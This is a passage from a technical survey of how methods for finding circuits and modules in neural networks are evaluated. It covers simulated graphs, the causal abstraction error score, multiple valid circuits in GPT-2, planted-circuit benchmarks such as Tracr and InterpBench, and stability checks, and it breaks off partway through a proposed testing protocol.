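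Not all studies took these precautions by 2026. For instance, Saulus and colleagues do not mention standardising when they describe how they generated UCAD's simulated data. In five of the 13 settings that make up UCAD's main average, the variables had a known layer order, so UCAD did not need variance to find causal directions. Variance may have helped it find them in the other eight.

### Conditions that simulations supply

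Even without accidental clues, a simulation usually gives a method conditions that it may not have in a trained network.

| Supplied by the simulation | Available in a trained network? |
|---|---|
| Independent noise in each variable | No, because the input fixes every activation, but resampling interventions can add variation |
| The right number of modules | No |
| Both kinds of anchor for every factor | Unknown |
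| Clean interventions | Yes for single components, although the new values may be unrealistic |
| No hidden common causes | Largely for neurons and heads once the input is included, but not for SAE features |
| Functions of the form that the method assumes | Unknown |
| Few variables | Only for coarse components, such as the 384 heads of GPT-2 medium |

UCAD's simulations met most of these conditions. For example, UCAD used linear functions where the simulated functions were linear, and small neural networks where they were nonlinear. Random weights also help, because they almost never produce the cancelling effects that can violate faithfulness in a trained network.

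The missing noise may matter less than the table suggests, at least for UCAD, which scored about as well without added noise as with it. The number of modules is probably a bigger problem. A method set to find three modules in a network that has five must merge some or leave some out, and a simulation that supplies the right number doesn't show which of these would happen.

### Tuning and the best of many runs

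Most methods have settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty, and many give different answers from different random starts. If researchers use the planted answer to pick the best run, they get a score they could not expect to achieve on a real network, where the true answer is unknown. For example, if the factor correlations (MCCs) of 60 runs vary around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the best run would score about 0.93 on average.

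Saulus and colleagues avoided this by training UCAD with 60 or 80 configurations on each graph, discarding runs that broke a constraint, and keeping the run that gave unseen data the highest likelihood. This rule doesn't use the planted factors, so it could also be used on a trained network. However, it works well only if the model with the highest likelihood also has the right factors. The best settings also varied a lot from graph to graph.

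Choosing a threshold can leak information about the true graph in the same way. Someone who tries ten thresholds for the weights in NOTEARS and reports the lowest SHD has used the true graph to choose the threshold.

Five graphs per setting is also a small sample. With 16 variables, nonlinear functions into the factors and no noise, UCAD had a mean MCC of 0.80 on layered graphs and 0.73 on unlayered ones. The standard deviations across graphs were 0.16 and 0.13, which give standard errors of about 0.07 and 0.06 for the means, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

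### Testing the scores themselves

Researchers also need to know whether their scores can detect a wrong explanation. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests more than thirty scores on ten systems with an agreed high-level explanation. For a simulated gas of 128 particles, the explanation is the ideal gas law or a refinement of it. For the transistors of the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, it is a model of the chip's logic gates or its instructions. Other systems include a predator-prey system, a gene network and a small transformer whose weights come from a compiler.

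For each system, they also made versions in which the explanation is wrong, for instance by fixing one bit in the processor at 0. They wanted a score to give an error of at most 0.10 for a correct explanation and at least 0.15 for a wrong one.

Some scores compare only outputs on ordinary inputs. Others compare how the outputs respond when the inputs change, or what information the internal states contain. None of these was reliable. The best-performing scores test causal abstraction by intervening inside the system and checking whether the explanation predicts the result.

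Six small test cases show errors that the other scores don't detect. In one, x determines both m and y, with m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2. A wrong explanation puts them in a chain, x → m → y, with y = 1.5m + 0.5. The system and the explanation give the same values for every input. When x = 1, for example, both give m = 3 and y = 5. But if we then set m to 0, y stays at 5 in the system, while the explanation predicts 0.5.

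Méloux and colleagues propose a score called the causal abstraction error (CAE):

CAE = average of D(prediction of the explanation, state map of the system's result)

D measures the difference between the two values, and the average runs over random interventions, often on several variables at once. Some interventions also disturb components that the explanation leaves out, which should not change the result if the explanation is right to omit them.

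CAE detected all six failures. A version that never disturbed the omitted components missed two. In one of those two systems, y is 1 if m is 1 or if exactly one of a and b is 1. Unless something disturbs a or b, y equals m, so an explanation that omits a and b looks perfect. This kind of check would be useful for UCAD, whose limit on arrows can leave many neurons outside every module.

Interchange intervention accuracy, a widely used alternative, detected only two of the six. It copies an internal value from one run into another and checks only the output. Suppose the system computes m = 2x and z = m + 3, while the explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. If we copy m from a run with x = 2, m is 4 in the system and 6 in the explanation, but z is 7 in both. CAE can find the mismatch by setting m to the same value in both. With m = 3, z is 6 in the system and 5 in the explanation.

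Whether this last case is an error depends on the units of m. If the state map multiplied the system's m by 1.5, the explanation would be exact. UCAD can recover the scale of a factor only up to a constant, so applying CAE to its factors would require the state map UCAD learned, not one fixed in advance.

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a wrong explanation almost every time. Detecting rare errors takes more. In one test, the compiled transformer ranked a list of numbers, and the wrong explanation failed only when the first number was the smallest. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list and did not depend on the size of the transformer. If an explanation fails on one intervention in 1,000, it would take about 3,000 interventions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

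The results favour CAE partly because the researchers built the six cases so that ordinary behaviour would not reveal the error. Scores based on ordinary behaviour were therefore bound to do badly. Few of the ten systems have omitted components to disturb. The gene network does, and the paper gives conflicting descriptions of the logic circuit. The evidence for the part of CAE that disturbs omitted components thus comes mainly from the small cases.

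CAE also has limits as a test for modules. The version in the study assigns each component to at most one high-level variable, so it would need extending to cover overlapping modules. CAE can only score an explanation that someone supplies. A sufficiently complicated state map could also make a bad explanation pass, as Sutter and colleagues showed for neural networks.

### The case for simulation

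Simulated graphs are favourable test conditions, so a method's failure on them is stronger evidence than its success, which may depend on conditions that a neural network lacks. For example, joint inference of groups and arrows gave different answers from different starting points on graphs with only four variables, so there is little reason to trust a single run on thousands of neurons.

Simulations are also the only setting where researchers can count every error. They can separate missing arrows from false ones, and errors in arrows from errors in modules. Discovering the variance artefact required knowing the true graph, because researchers cannot calculate varsortability without it.

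Methods can also be tested on a man-made system whose structure is known. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor. Engineers had designed the chip in modules, and Jonas and Kording could observe all of it, but the methods failed to recover its high-level organisation.

Simulations also let researchers change one condition at a time. They could start with a graph that a method recovers well, then add exact copies of some variables, redundant pairs or cancelling effects, or supply the wrong number of modules. Each change would show how much accuracy the method loses because of one feature of real networks.

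## Why real networks have no known correct structure

Unlike a microprocessor, a trained network has no designer's plan that shows its modules. Researchers can read every weight and record every activation and still not know what the modules are.

The argument that weights and behaviour do not settle the question has four premises:

1. The wiring shows which components can influence one another, and in a transformer almost all of them can.
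2. Training rewards a network for its outputs, not for how it organises the work.
3. Several internal arrangements can account for the same behaviour, even within one network.
4. The units to be grouped, such as neurons, heads or features, are themselves a choice.

Each premise has a serious objection, but a very small network is enough to show that the problem is real.

### A network with two good groupings

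Suppose a network should answer yes if exactly one of its two inputs, x and y, is on. It has four hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x − y), h₂ = max(0, y − x), h₃ = max(0, x + y), h₄ = max(0, x + y − 1)

The output is ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ½h₃ − h₄, and the network answers yes if this is above ¼.

One grouping puts h₁ and h₂ in one module and h₃ and h₄ in another. Each module adds ½ to the output when the inputs differ and nothing otherwise, so the network has two copies of the same detector. Another grouping puts h₁, h₂ and h₃ together and leaves h₄ on its own. The large module adds 1 when at least one input is on, and h₄ subtracts 1 when both are on.

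| x, y | From {h₁, h₂} | From {h₃, h₄} | From {h₁, h₂, h₃} | From {h₄} | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Both groupings predict the network's output for every input and the effect of ablating one of their modules, but they describe the network differently. The first describes a detector with a spare, and correctly predicts that the network can lose either copy and still give the right answer. The second describes two different steps, and correctly predicts that without h₄ the network wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on.

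More recordings would not help, since the table already covers every input. A later layer could decide between the first two answers, for example if one of its neurons received input only from h₁ and h₂, but this network has none. Defining modules by shared causes and effects gives a third answer, a single module, because all four neurons receive the same inputs and feed the same output.

### What the wiring leaves open

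GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) counts 32,491 connections among these components and the model's input and output, treating each head's three inputs separately. The order of the layers determines almost all of these connections, so we can learn little about modules from them.

Deleting the weak connections in a network does not reliably expose its modules. Clusters of strong connections, like those that Filan and colleagues found, need not match functions. Many weak connections can also add up to a large effect, and someone has to choose the cut-off. The weights determine the whole computation, but there is no rule for deciding which parts of it belong together.

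### What training leaves open

Networks with the same behaviour can use different algorithms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva built 100 transformers for each algorithm, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate.

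Those algorithms were written by hand, but ordinary training also produces differences between networks. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the answer in each network. A set qualified if copying its activity from a run on another sequence made the output match that sequence's answer more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

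Training does affect how a network is organised, however. Lange and colleagues found that dropout changes how strongly units cluster, and related models often learn similar solutions. Sun and Toneva compared language models on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Their score is near 1 when the internal activity of two models is as similar as that of two versions of the same model. It averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two families. Training may therefore greatly narrow the range of possible organisations, but nobody can yet derive the resulting organisation from the training procedure.

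### Many circuits in one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one mechanistic explanation of a network can meet the usual standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, the task in the example above. The network was small enough for them to test every subnetwork by deleting everything outside it.

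One study found 85 subnetworks, or circuits, that gave the right answer every time. It then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched the neuron's activity. Each circuit allowed about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, or roughly 45,500 explanations in total.

Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit also leaves more than one answer. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for computing XOR and searched for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps when activity was copied from one run to another. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

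The number of explanations also grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

These counts probably overstate the number of distinct mechanisms, because circuits that differ by only one connection are counted separately. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which leaves many ways to label the neurons. A language model has to work on far more varied inputs, which might rule out most of the alternatives.

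Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, nevertheless found alternatives in GPT-2. They searched for a set of connections that performs the IOI task with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The first set had 1,158 connections and the second 1,289. Both chose the right name every time, and they shared 96 connections. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

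It is less clear that GPT-2 normally uses both sets of connections. When Chen and colleagues removed the first set from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names, even though 93% of the second set remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second set works only when the rest of the model is inactive. In the XOR example, by contrast, removing one copy of the detector leaves the other working.

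### Different circuits, same mechanism

Circuits can also look different because a search picks different parts of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. The researchers varied only how common the words were. They ran ACDC three times for each of five conditions in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

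Circuits for words of different frequency shared from 37% of their edges in the largest model to 76% in the smallest. Circuits from repeated runs on the same frequency band shared only slightly more, between 39% and 80%, so the differences between bands are weak evidence of specialisation. The circuits also worked on each other's words. Edges found for only one condition raised accuracy on the others by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions were enough to produce nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

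To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall an answer from memory, depending on the first token. In six models, ablation confirmed that these two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. This time, the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

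The results leave three explanations for why circuits vary:

- The search is unstable and returns different edges from run to run.
- One mechanism contains many small subgraphs that are each good enough.
- The model has several independent routes to the same answer.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides direct evidence for the first two. The third is possible, but testing it would require ablating several circuits together. The study also treats each head or MLP block as a whole, so it could miss specialisation within a head or block.

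Mahale disputes that such circuits are interchangeable. He ran circuit discovery for indirect object identification (IOI) on GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of settings from published code, 7,561 of which produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. Two circuits agreed on which prompts they got right hardly more often than chance would predict, given their accuracy.

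But a third of these circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest ones were right about half the time. Circuits that perform near chance will disagree whatever mechanism they come from. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* avoids this problem in its larger models, where each circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. It is therefore better evidence on whether good circuits are interchangeable, though only for simple tasks.

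The correct structure can vary even within one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task can work poorly on another, which suggests a real difference in mechanism. Researchers therefore need to test each circuit on the inputs used to find the other before deciding whether the two reflect different mechanisms.

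### How unique the important parts are

Some studies find much less freedom. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how four models represent whether something is alive. Patching only the 20 highest-ranked edges removed over 90% of their normal performance on the study's measure, although the circuits sufficient for the task were often large. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports that, on four tasks, the edges that mattered most in the full model also mattered in the circuit.

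He and colleagues found a nearly unique answer in five models with GPT-2 small's architecture that differed only in their random seed. In each model, exactly one pair of the 144 attention heads was enough to carry the answer on the IOI task. GPT-2 small itself needed three heads.

The amount of freedom in choosing a structure may depend on the prompt. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one whose answer is Scar, Simba's enemy in *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, in this case "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This usually changed the preferred answer to Simba.

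Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had a weak preference for the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where the preference was strong. A weak preference takes less to overturn, so two small subsets can each be enough without being two copies of a mechanism. Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

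These findings limit the third premise but do not eliminate it, because researchers can know that 20 edges are essential without knowing whether they belong to one module or five.

### The choice of units

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two levels of description in each of five language models, using six tasks that included addition, IOI and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of units with the highest EAP-ig scores. They defined a task's circuit as the units kept for at least half of the examples.

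| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Unrelated tasks seem to use the same attention heads and MLP blocks but separate sets of neurons, which also seem to change from one example to the next. SAE features in Gemma-2-2B gave results similar to those for neurons.

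The scoring method also affects which circuit is found. With heads and MLP blocks as the units, EAP-ig and a second method, relevance patching, produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by 23%, while EAP-ig circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

The component and neuron levels need not conflict. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block but different neurons. Li and Subramani also suggest that some sharing is real, because general-purpose parts could help a model handle new tasks. On this view, researchers should use neurons because they give the more detailed description, but would then need to explain how a module can consist of neurons that rarely recur from one example to the next.

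Learned features are not a neutral alternative. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that they are one of several possible ways to divide up a model's activity, so the mechanisms built from them are not unique.

Data can still rule out many descriptions of a network, even if several good ones remain. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) described GPT-2 small's activity on IOI prompts using three attributes: the repeated name, the other name and which name comes first. They call the choice of attributes a crucial modelling decision, and some choices approximate the activity badly. The alternatives they tried did no better than these three, and one set that was more flexible learned to approximate the same features.

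### Circuits found by hand

The circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small is the best-known candidate for a reference answer. Kevin Wang and colleagues found it by hand in 2022, using repeated interventions. As Makelov and colleagues describe it, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and works roughly like this:

1. Some heads detect which name appears twice, and where.
2. Other heads pass this information to the end of the sentence.
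3. There, "name mover" heads avoid the repeated name and copy the remaining one to the output.

The classes resemble modules, and several experiments support the roles assigned to them. A method that finds no module for the name movers has probably missed something. But a method that finds an extra head or groups the heads differently is not necessarily wrong.

The circuit depends on decisions that other researchers could make differently. Its units are attention heads, so it does not break down what the MLP blocks do. Its discoverers used sentences with a fixed pattern and measured each component's importance by the difference between the log-probabilities of the two names. Later work cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that the circuit can fail on some ordinary inputs outside that pattern. Its size also depends on the question being studied. He and colleagues needed only three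 heads to carry the answer from one prompt to another. The 26-head circuit also includes heads that prepare the answer, oppose it or take over when others fail.

Chen and colleagues object more generally that scoring a method against one reference circuit assumes that only one mechanism exists. If there are several, a method loses points for finding a valid circuit other than the reference. The hand-found circuit is better treated as a set of tested claims about particular heads, some stronger than others. It is good evidence that certain heads matter, but much weaker evidence that the remaining heads do not.

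### Three meanings of "no known structure"

The lack of a known correct structure is compatible with three quite different claims about a trained network. Researchers could tell these claims apart by comparing groupings across methods, repeated runs and kinds of unit, and by testing the groupings on interventions not used to find them.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A correct modular structure exists, but nobody knows it | Different methods converge as data increase, and groups of neurons fit inside groups of larger components |
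| Structure exists only relative to a level of description | Groupings are stable and predictive at each level, but those at different levels cut across each other |
| There are no modules to find | At every level, groupings predict new interventions no better than random groups of the same sizes |

The XOR example is a reason not to assume in advance that a network has one correct structure. Even when we know everything about that network, two groupings work equally well, so neither is the single correct one. Larger networks have later layers that could break such ties, and the shared core of the copying circuits shows that different searches can partly converge.

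Sun and Toneva build the second claim into their definitions. They argue that comparing algorithms without fixing a level of description leads to absurd results about which are equivalent. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. If modules are like this, researchers can reasonably choose the grouping that best serves their purpose, such as predicting the effect of an ablation.

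The third claim is the hardest to establish, because a weak method also misses modules that exist. A negative result is informative only if the same method finds the modules in a similar network where they are known. The claim could also hold for some behaviours and not others. For example, a model might copy text with a small set of attention heads but spread its knowledge of history over most of its neurons.

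Current evidence fits the second claim best, but not strongly. Li and Subramani's comparison shows that the results depend on the choice of units, but it compares lists of important components for six tasks. It does not divide a model into modules or test how one module affects another.

Narrower questions can have definite answers in the meantime. He and colleagues tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and confirmed 220 with a controlled risk of error. A typical claim is that some set of at most two attention heads carries the answer. Such a claim specifies the units, the intervention and the threshold for success, which the question "What are the modules?" does not specify.

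## Tests on networks with built-in structure and tests without an answer key

Researchers have built some neural networks to follow a plan written in advance. They can score a method against that plan, as they would on a simulated graph, but the recordings come from a working transformer whose components have no independent noise.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some operations change each token's value separately, as an MLP does, and others average values over a chosen set of tokens, as an attention head does.

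One program calculates, at each token, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "x a c x", the answers are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph of operations. Here, is_x marks each token with 1 or 0 and feeds frac_prevs, which averages the marks.
2. List the values each variable can take.
3. Translate each operation into ready-made weights. The variable is_x becomes an MLP block and frac_prevs an attention head.
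4. Arrange the blocks in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own directions in the residual stream, which no other variable can use.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. One MLP block and one attention head do all the computation, and the remaining blocks do nothing.

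Compiled models are too easy a test because most of their weights and activations are zero. A method could find the circuit just by discarding the components that are always inactive. Lindner and colleagues also compressed compiled models into fewer dimensions, which forces variables to share directions, but those components remain inactive.

### Training a network to follow a planted circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, keep the known circuit but train new weights to carry it out. Their collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. For the compiled programs, the training works like this:

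1. Match the parts. Each MLP block in the compiled model corresponds to the MLP block in the same layer of the new network, and each attention head to a randomly chosen head in that layer. The new network has up to four heads per layer, so some heads have no counterpart.
2. Penalise wrong answers on ordinary inputs.
3. Pick a matched component and two inputs. In both models, run the first input with that component's activation copied from the second, and penalise any difference between the models' outputs.
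4. Pick an unmatched component and make the same kind of swap in the new network. Penalise any departure from the correct answer for the first input.
5. Continue until the network passes all the swap tests on validation data.

Suppose the first input is "x a c" and the second is "x x a". The final answer for the first is ⅓. If is_x is copied from the second input, the compiled model averages 1, 1 and 0 and gives ⅔, so the new network must also give ⅔ when its MLP activation is copied from the second input. If a spare head's activation is copied instead, the answer must stay at ⅓.

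An earlier training method left out step 4, and components outside the planned circuit affected the output. With step 4, these components had little effect when Gupta and colleagues swapped their activations or replaced them with averages, but some changed the output when set to zero. For example, a head outside the circuit could add 0.5 to every answer while another part of the network subtracts 0.5. Swaps and averages leave this constant in place, but zeroing the head shifts the answer by 0.5. Gupta and colleagues concede that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

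Step 4 may have another gap because it swaps only one spare component at a time. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) suggest in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* that two spare heads could do the same job, each compensating when the other is swapped. They instead include each spare component in a swap with 50% probability, so some swaps disable both. They also report that a few early InterpBench tasks do not work as intended or amount to memorisation.

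The trained weights are distributed much like an ordinary network's, but the networks are unusual in other ways. Each performs a single task, none has the normalisation layers of a standard transformer, and their gradients are very small, perhaps because training continued until the swap tests were perfect. Small gradients may explain why plain EAP did poorly on the benchmark while ACDC and EAP-ig did well, so the ranking of methods might not hold for language models. Gupta and colleagues treat the benchmark as a minimum standard, since a method that cannot find circuits here is unlikely to find them in a large model. CircuitLasso missed more than half of the true arrows on these networks, so it does not clearly meet that standard.

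### From planted circuits to planted modules

Planting a circuit often fails and can take days of training. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, applied the same training to 30 more programs. In 21 cases the trained network failed to reproduce the program's behaviour, and one program did not compile in time, which left eight. The IOI model in *MIB* (2025), trained in a similar way, took 70 hours on one high-end processor.

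Tan and colleagues used the enlarged collection to train a graph neural network to recognise circuit edges, then tested it on 16 networks it had not seen. The median score, measured as the probability that a true edge ranks above a false one, was 0.946. Because circuits are sparse, a true edge can still rank below many false ones at this score. In a network with 5 true edges and 195 false ones, it would rank below about 10 false ones on average. Preventing edges from exchanging information lowered the median only to 0.926, so most of the performance came from each edge's own activations and gradients.

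These circuits are also too small to test a method for finding modules. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, labelled the role of all 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits. The circuits averaged 1.94 components each, and the largest had ten. The labels could help score explanations of what a module does once it has been found. The best of four language models chose the right label from five options for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label.

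The IOI model in InterpBench comes closer to having modules because Gupta and colleagues assigned each step of the circuit to a whole layer. But the planted groups therefore coincide with layers, so a method that grouped components by layer would appear to succeed.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained transformers on several tasks at once, such as checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated letters, and built the circuits for different tasks to overlap by routing them through the same MLP blocks. A token at the start of each input specifies the task. These networks could be used to test whether a method allows modules to share a component, although the circuits do not share attention heads. Anders and Garriga-Alonso did not have time to check whether single neurons served more than one task.

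The swap tests could be extended to plant larger modules. The training formula already allows a variable in the program to correspond to a set of components, so one could assign is_x to six heads spread over three layers and always swap all six together. However, one head could encode is_x by itself while the other five contributed nothing, and every swap test would still pass. The training would need a further penalty to make the network use all six heads.

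### Removing parts one at a time and in pairs

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* uses a hand-built system in which the relations between components are known as well as their individual importance. Its 24 components have six kinds of role:

| Role | Number | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | large |
| Redundant | 3 pairs | small for either member, large for both |
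| Complementary | 3 pairs | large for either member, little more for both |
| Replaceable | 2 pairs | large for the active member, until its standby takes over |
| Peripheral | 3 | small |
| Neutral | 2 | none |

The study removed each component individually, removed 56 pairs of components and tried a few substitutions. A regression model then predicted the effects of the untested interventions.

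Removing one component at a time ranked all the critical components correctly, and so did sorting by the size of the weights. Single removals could not identify redundant pairs. The study ranked all 276 pairs by how likely they were to be redundant and scored the ranking by average precision, which is 1 if the three true pairs come first and about 0.01 for a random order. Adding up single effects scored 0.01 because this rule predicts no interaction for any pair. The model trained on paired removals scored 0.54 and predicted the correct sign of the interaction for 58 of 60 redundant pairs.

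It failed on complementary pairs, with an average precision of 0.016 and the correct sign in 18% of cases. Checks on the constructed system had confirmed that these interactions existed, so removing each of the 276 pairs in turn would have revealed them. That is feasible for 24 components, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs.

In a second experiment, raising the number of paired removals from 4 to 56 cut the average prediction error from 0.034 to 0.015. Choosing pairs by similar wiring, correlated activity and large single effects worked no better than choosing them at random. This suggests that recordings are of little help in deciding which pairs to test, at least in this system.

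Jonas and Kording's 2017 microprocessor study shows how relying on single removals can mislead. They simulated the chip running three video games and disabled its transistors one at a time. Disabling some of them stopped only one game. Those transistors carry out simple operations that the game happens to need, so it would be wrong to conclude that the chip has transistors specifically for Donkey Kong. An analysis of the chip's activity found its clock signal and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But the methods missed the division into registers, an arithmetic unit and an instruction decoder that an engineer would use to explain the chip.

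### Agreement across samples and training runs

An ordinary language model has no known modular structure to compare proposed modules with. Researchers can still check whether a proposed module has the properties a real one should have, although wrong modules can have them too.

One such property is stability. If a method finds different groups in two random halves of the data, at least one grouping is unreliable. Comparing training runs is harder, because neuron 50 in one network has no special relation to neuron 50 in another. Researchers have to match modules by the inputs that the modules respond to or by the effects of ablating them.

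Even simple measures of stability can mislead when they depend on how ties are broken. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads across versions of a transformer with 1,024 heads. The overlap was high when they broke ties by a fixed rule, but fell sharply when they broke ties at random. If every head had the same score, always taking the first ten on the list would give perfect agreement, while two random sets of ten would share 0.1 heads on average.

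A wrong module can also be stable because it reflects a regular pattern in the text. For example, a method that groups features by coactivity would put those for "salt" and "pepper" together in every sample and every training run, even if they feed different outputs. Stability therefore rules out only groupings that depend on chance.

Agreement between circuits also does not show that they reproduce a model's behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that moderate overlap between two circuits does not predict how faithfully they do so.

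### Agreement across subsets of variables

In *Self-Compatibility*, Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) check a causal discovery method by running it on different subsets of the variables. If no single causal model can account for all the resulting graphs, at least one graph is wrong.

In the earlier case, an unrecorded signal leads regression to produce a false arrow from F to G. If another subset includes the signal, the arrow disappears from that subset's graph. The two graphs then imply incompatible effects on G of changing F, which exposes the error. But if the signal is missing from every subset, the false arrow appears each time and passes the test.

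Faller and colleagues say that passing the test is necessary for a good result but not sufficient. They argue that passing is still strong evidence when compatibility tightly restricts the data. A method that never draws any arrows would agree with itself on every subset, but that agreement would not be evidence that its graphs are correct.

The algorithm in *ION-C* (2024) returns every graph consistent with a set of overlapping graphs. There can be several, and choosing among them requires more information or experiments. If the overlapping graphs contain errors, all the returned graphs may be wrong even though they fit them.

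*Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out* (2024) turns the idea into a prediction test. In the chain A → B → C from the background section, someone who had never recorded A and C together could predict their correlation by multiplying the correlation between A and B by the one between B and C, which gives 0.58, and then check it. The fork A ← B → C implies the same correlation, so it would pass the test even if the chain were correct.

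A similar check for modules would be to leave out some components, repeat the grouping, and see whether the remaining components stay together. Grouping by layer passes this check perfectly, because two heads from layer 5 end up together whichever other components are left out, even if their functions are unrelated.

### Predicting interventions on a whole group

A causal claim about a module should predict the results of experiments that weren't used to find the module. For example, researchers could ablate the module's members one at a time, predict the effect of ablating the whole group, and then test that prediction.

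Unrelated components can pass this test. Suppose A and B are unrelated, and ablating A lowers one output by 0.2 while ablating B lowers another by 0.3. Adding these effects exactly predicts the result of ablating both. In the 24-component system, most pairs do not interact, so adding effects had an average error of 0.004 on pairs held out from training, compared with 0.027 for the model trained on paired removals. On pairs chosen for their interactions, adding effects had the larger error, 0.054 compared with the model's 0.028.

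A stricter test checks whether the group acts as a unit. Suppose the proposed module passes on only the sum of A and B. Raising A by 1 and lowering B by 1 should then have no effect on anything downstream. If A and B feed different outputs, both outputs will change and the module fails the test. For attention heads, a researcher could run a similar test by replacing the group's activity with its activity on another prompt that should give the module the same value.

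### Comparison with random groups

Ablating any eight heads may damage a model, so researchers need to know how much damage ablating a random group of the same size would cause. Shilov and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their shuffled communities.

Ablating a proposed module can do more damage than ablating random groups just because its components are important in general. For example, ablating eight of the components that Li and Subramani found in the circuits for all their tasks would probably hurt performance on any of those tasks more than ablating eight random components, but the eight need not form a module for any of them. Random groups should therefore come from the same layers as the proposed module and contain components with similar individual effects. Testing the module on unrelated tasks also helps show whether its effect is specific to the task it was proposed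 for.

Idle members are harder to detect. If one head produces the whole effect and the other seven contribute nothing, the group of eight can still outperform nearly every random group. Removing members one at a time would reveal the idle ones, but redundant members would look idle too. Only removing members in combination can distinguish idle members from redundant ones.

### A protocol for one proposed module

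Suppose a learned causal graph for GPT-2 small contains a module of eight attention heads that detects which name appears twice. An arrow runs from this module to a second group of heads, which copies the other name to the output. On "When John and Mary went to the beach, John gave the drink to", the right answer is "Mary". A researcher could test the module and the arrow as follows:

1. Before testing, write down the heads, the predicted effects and the size of effect that would count as success. Set aside 200 prompts, half of them with sentence patterns not used to find the module.
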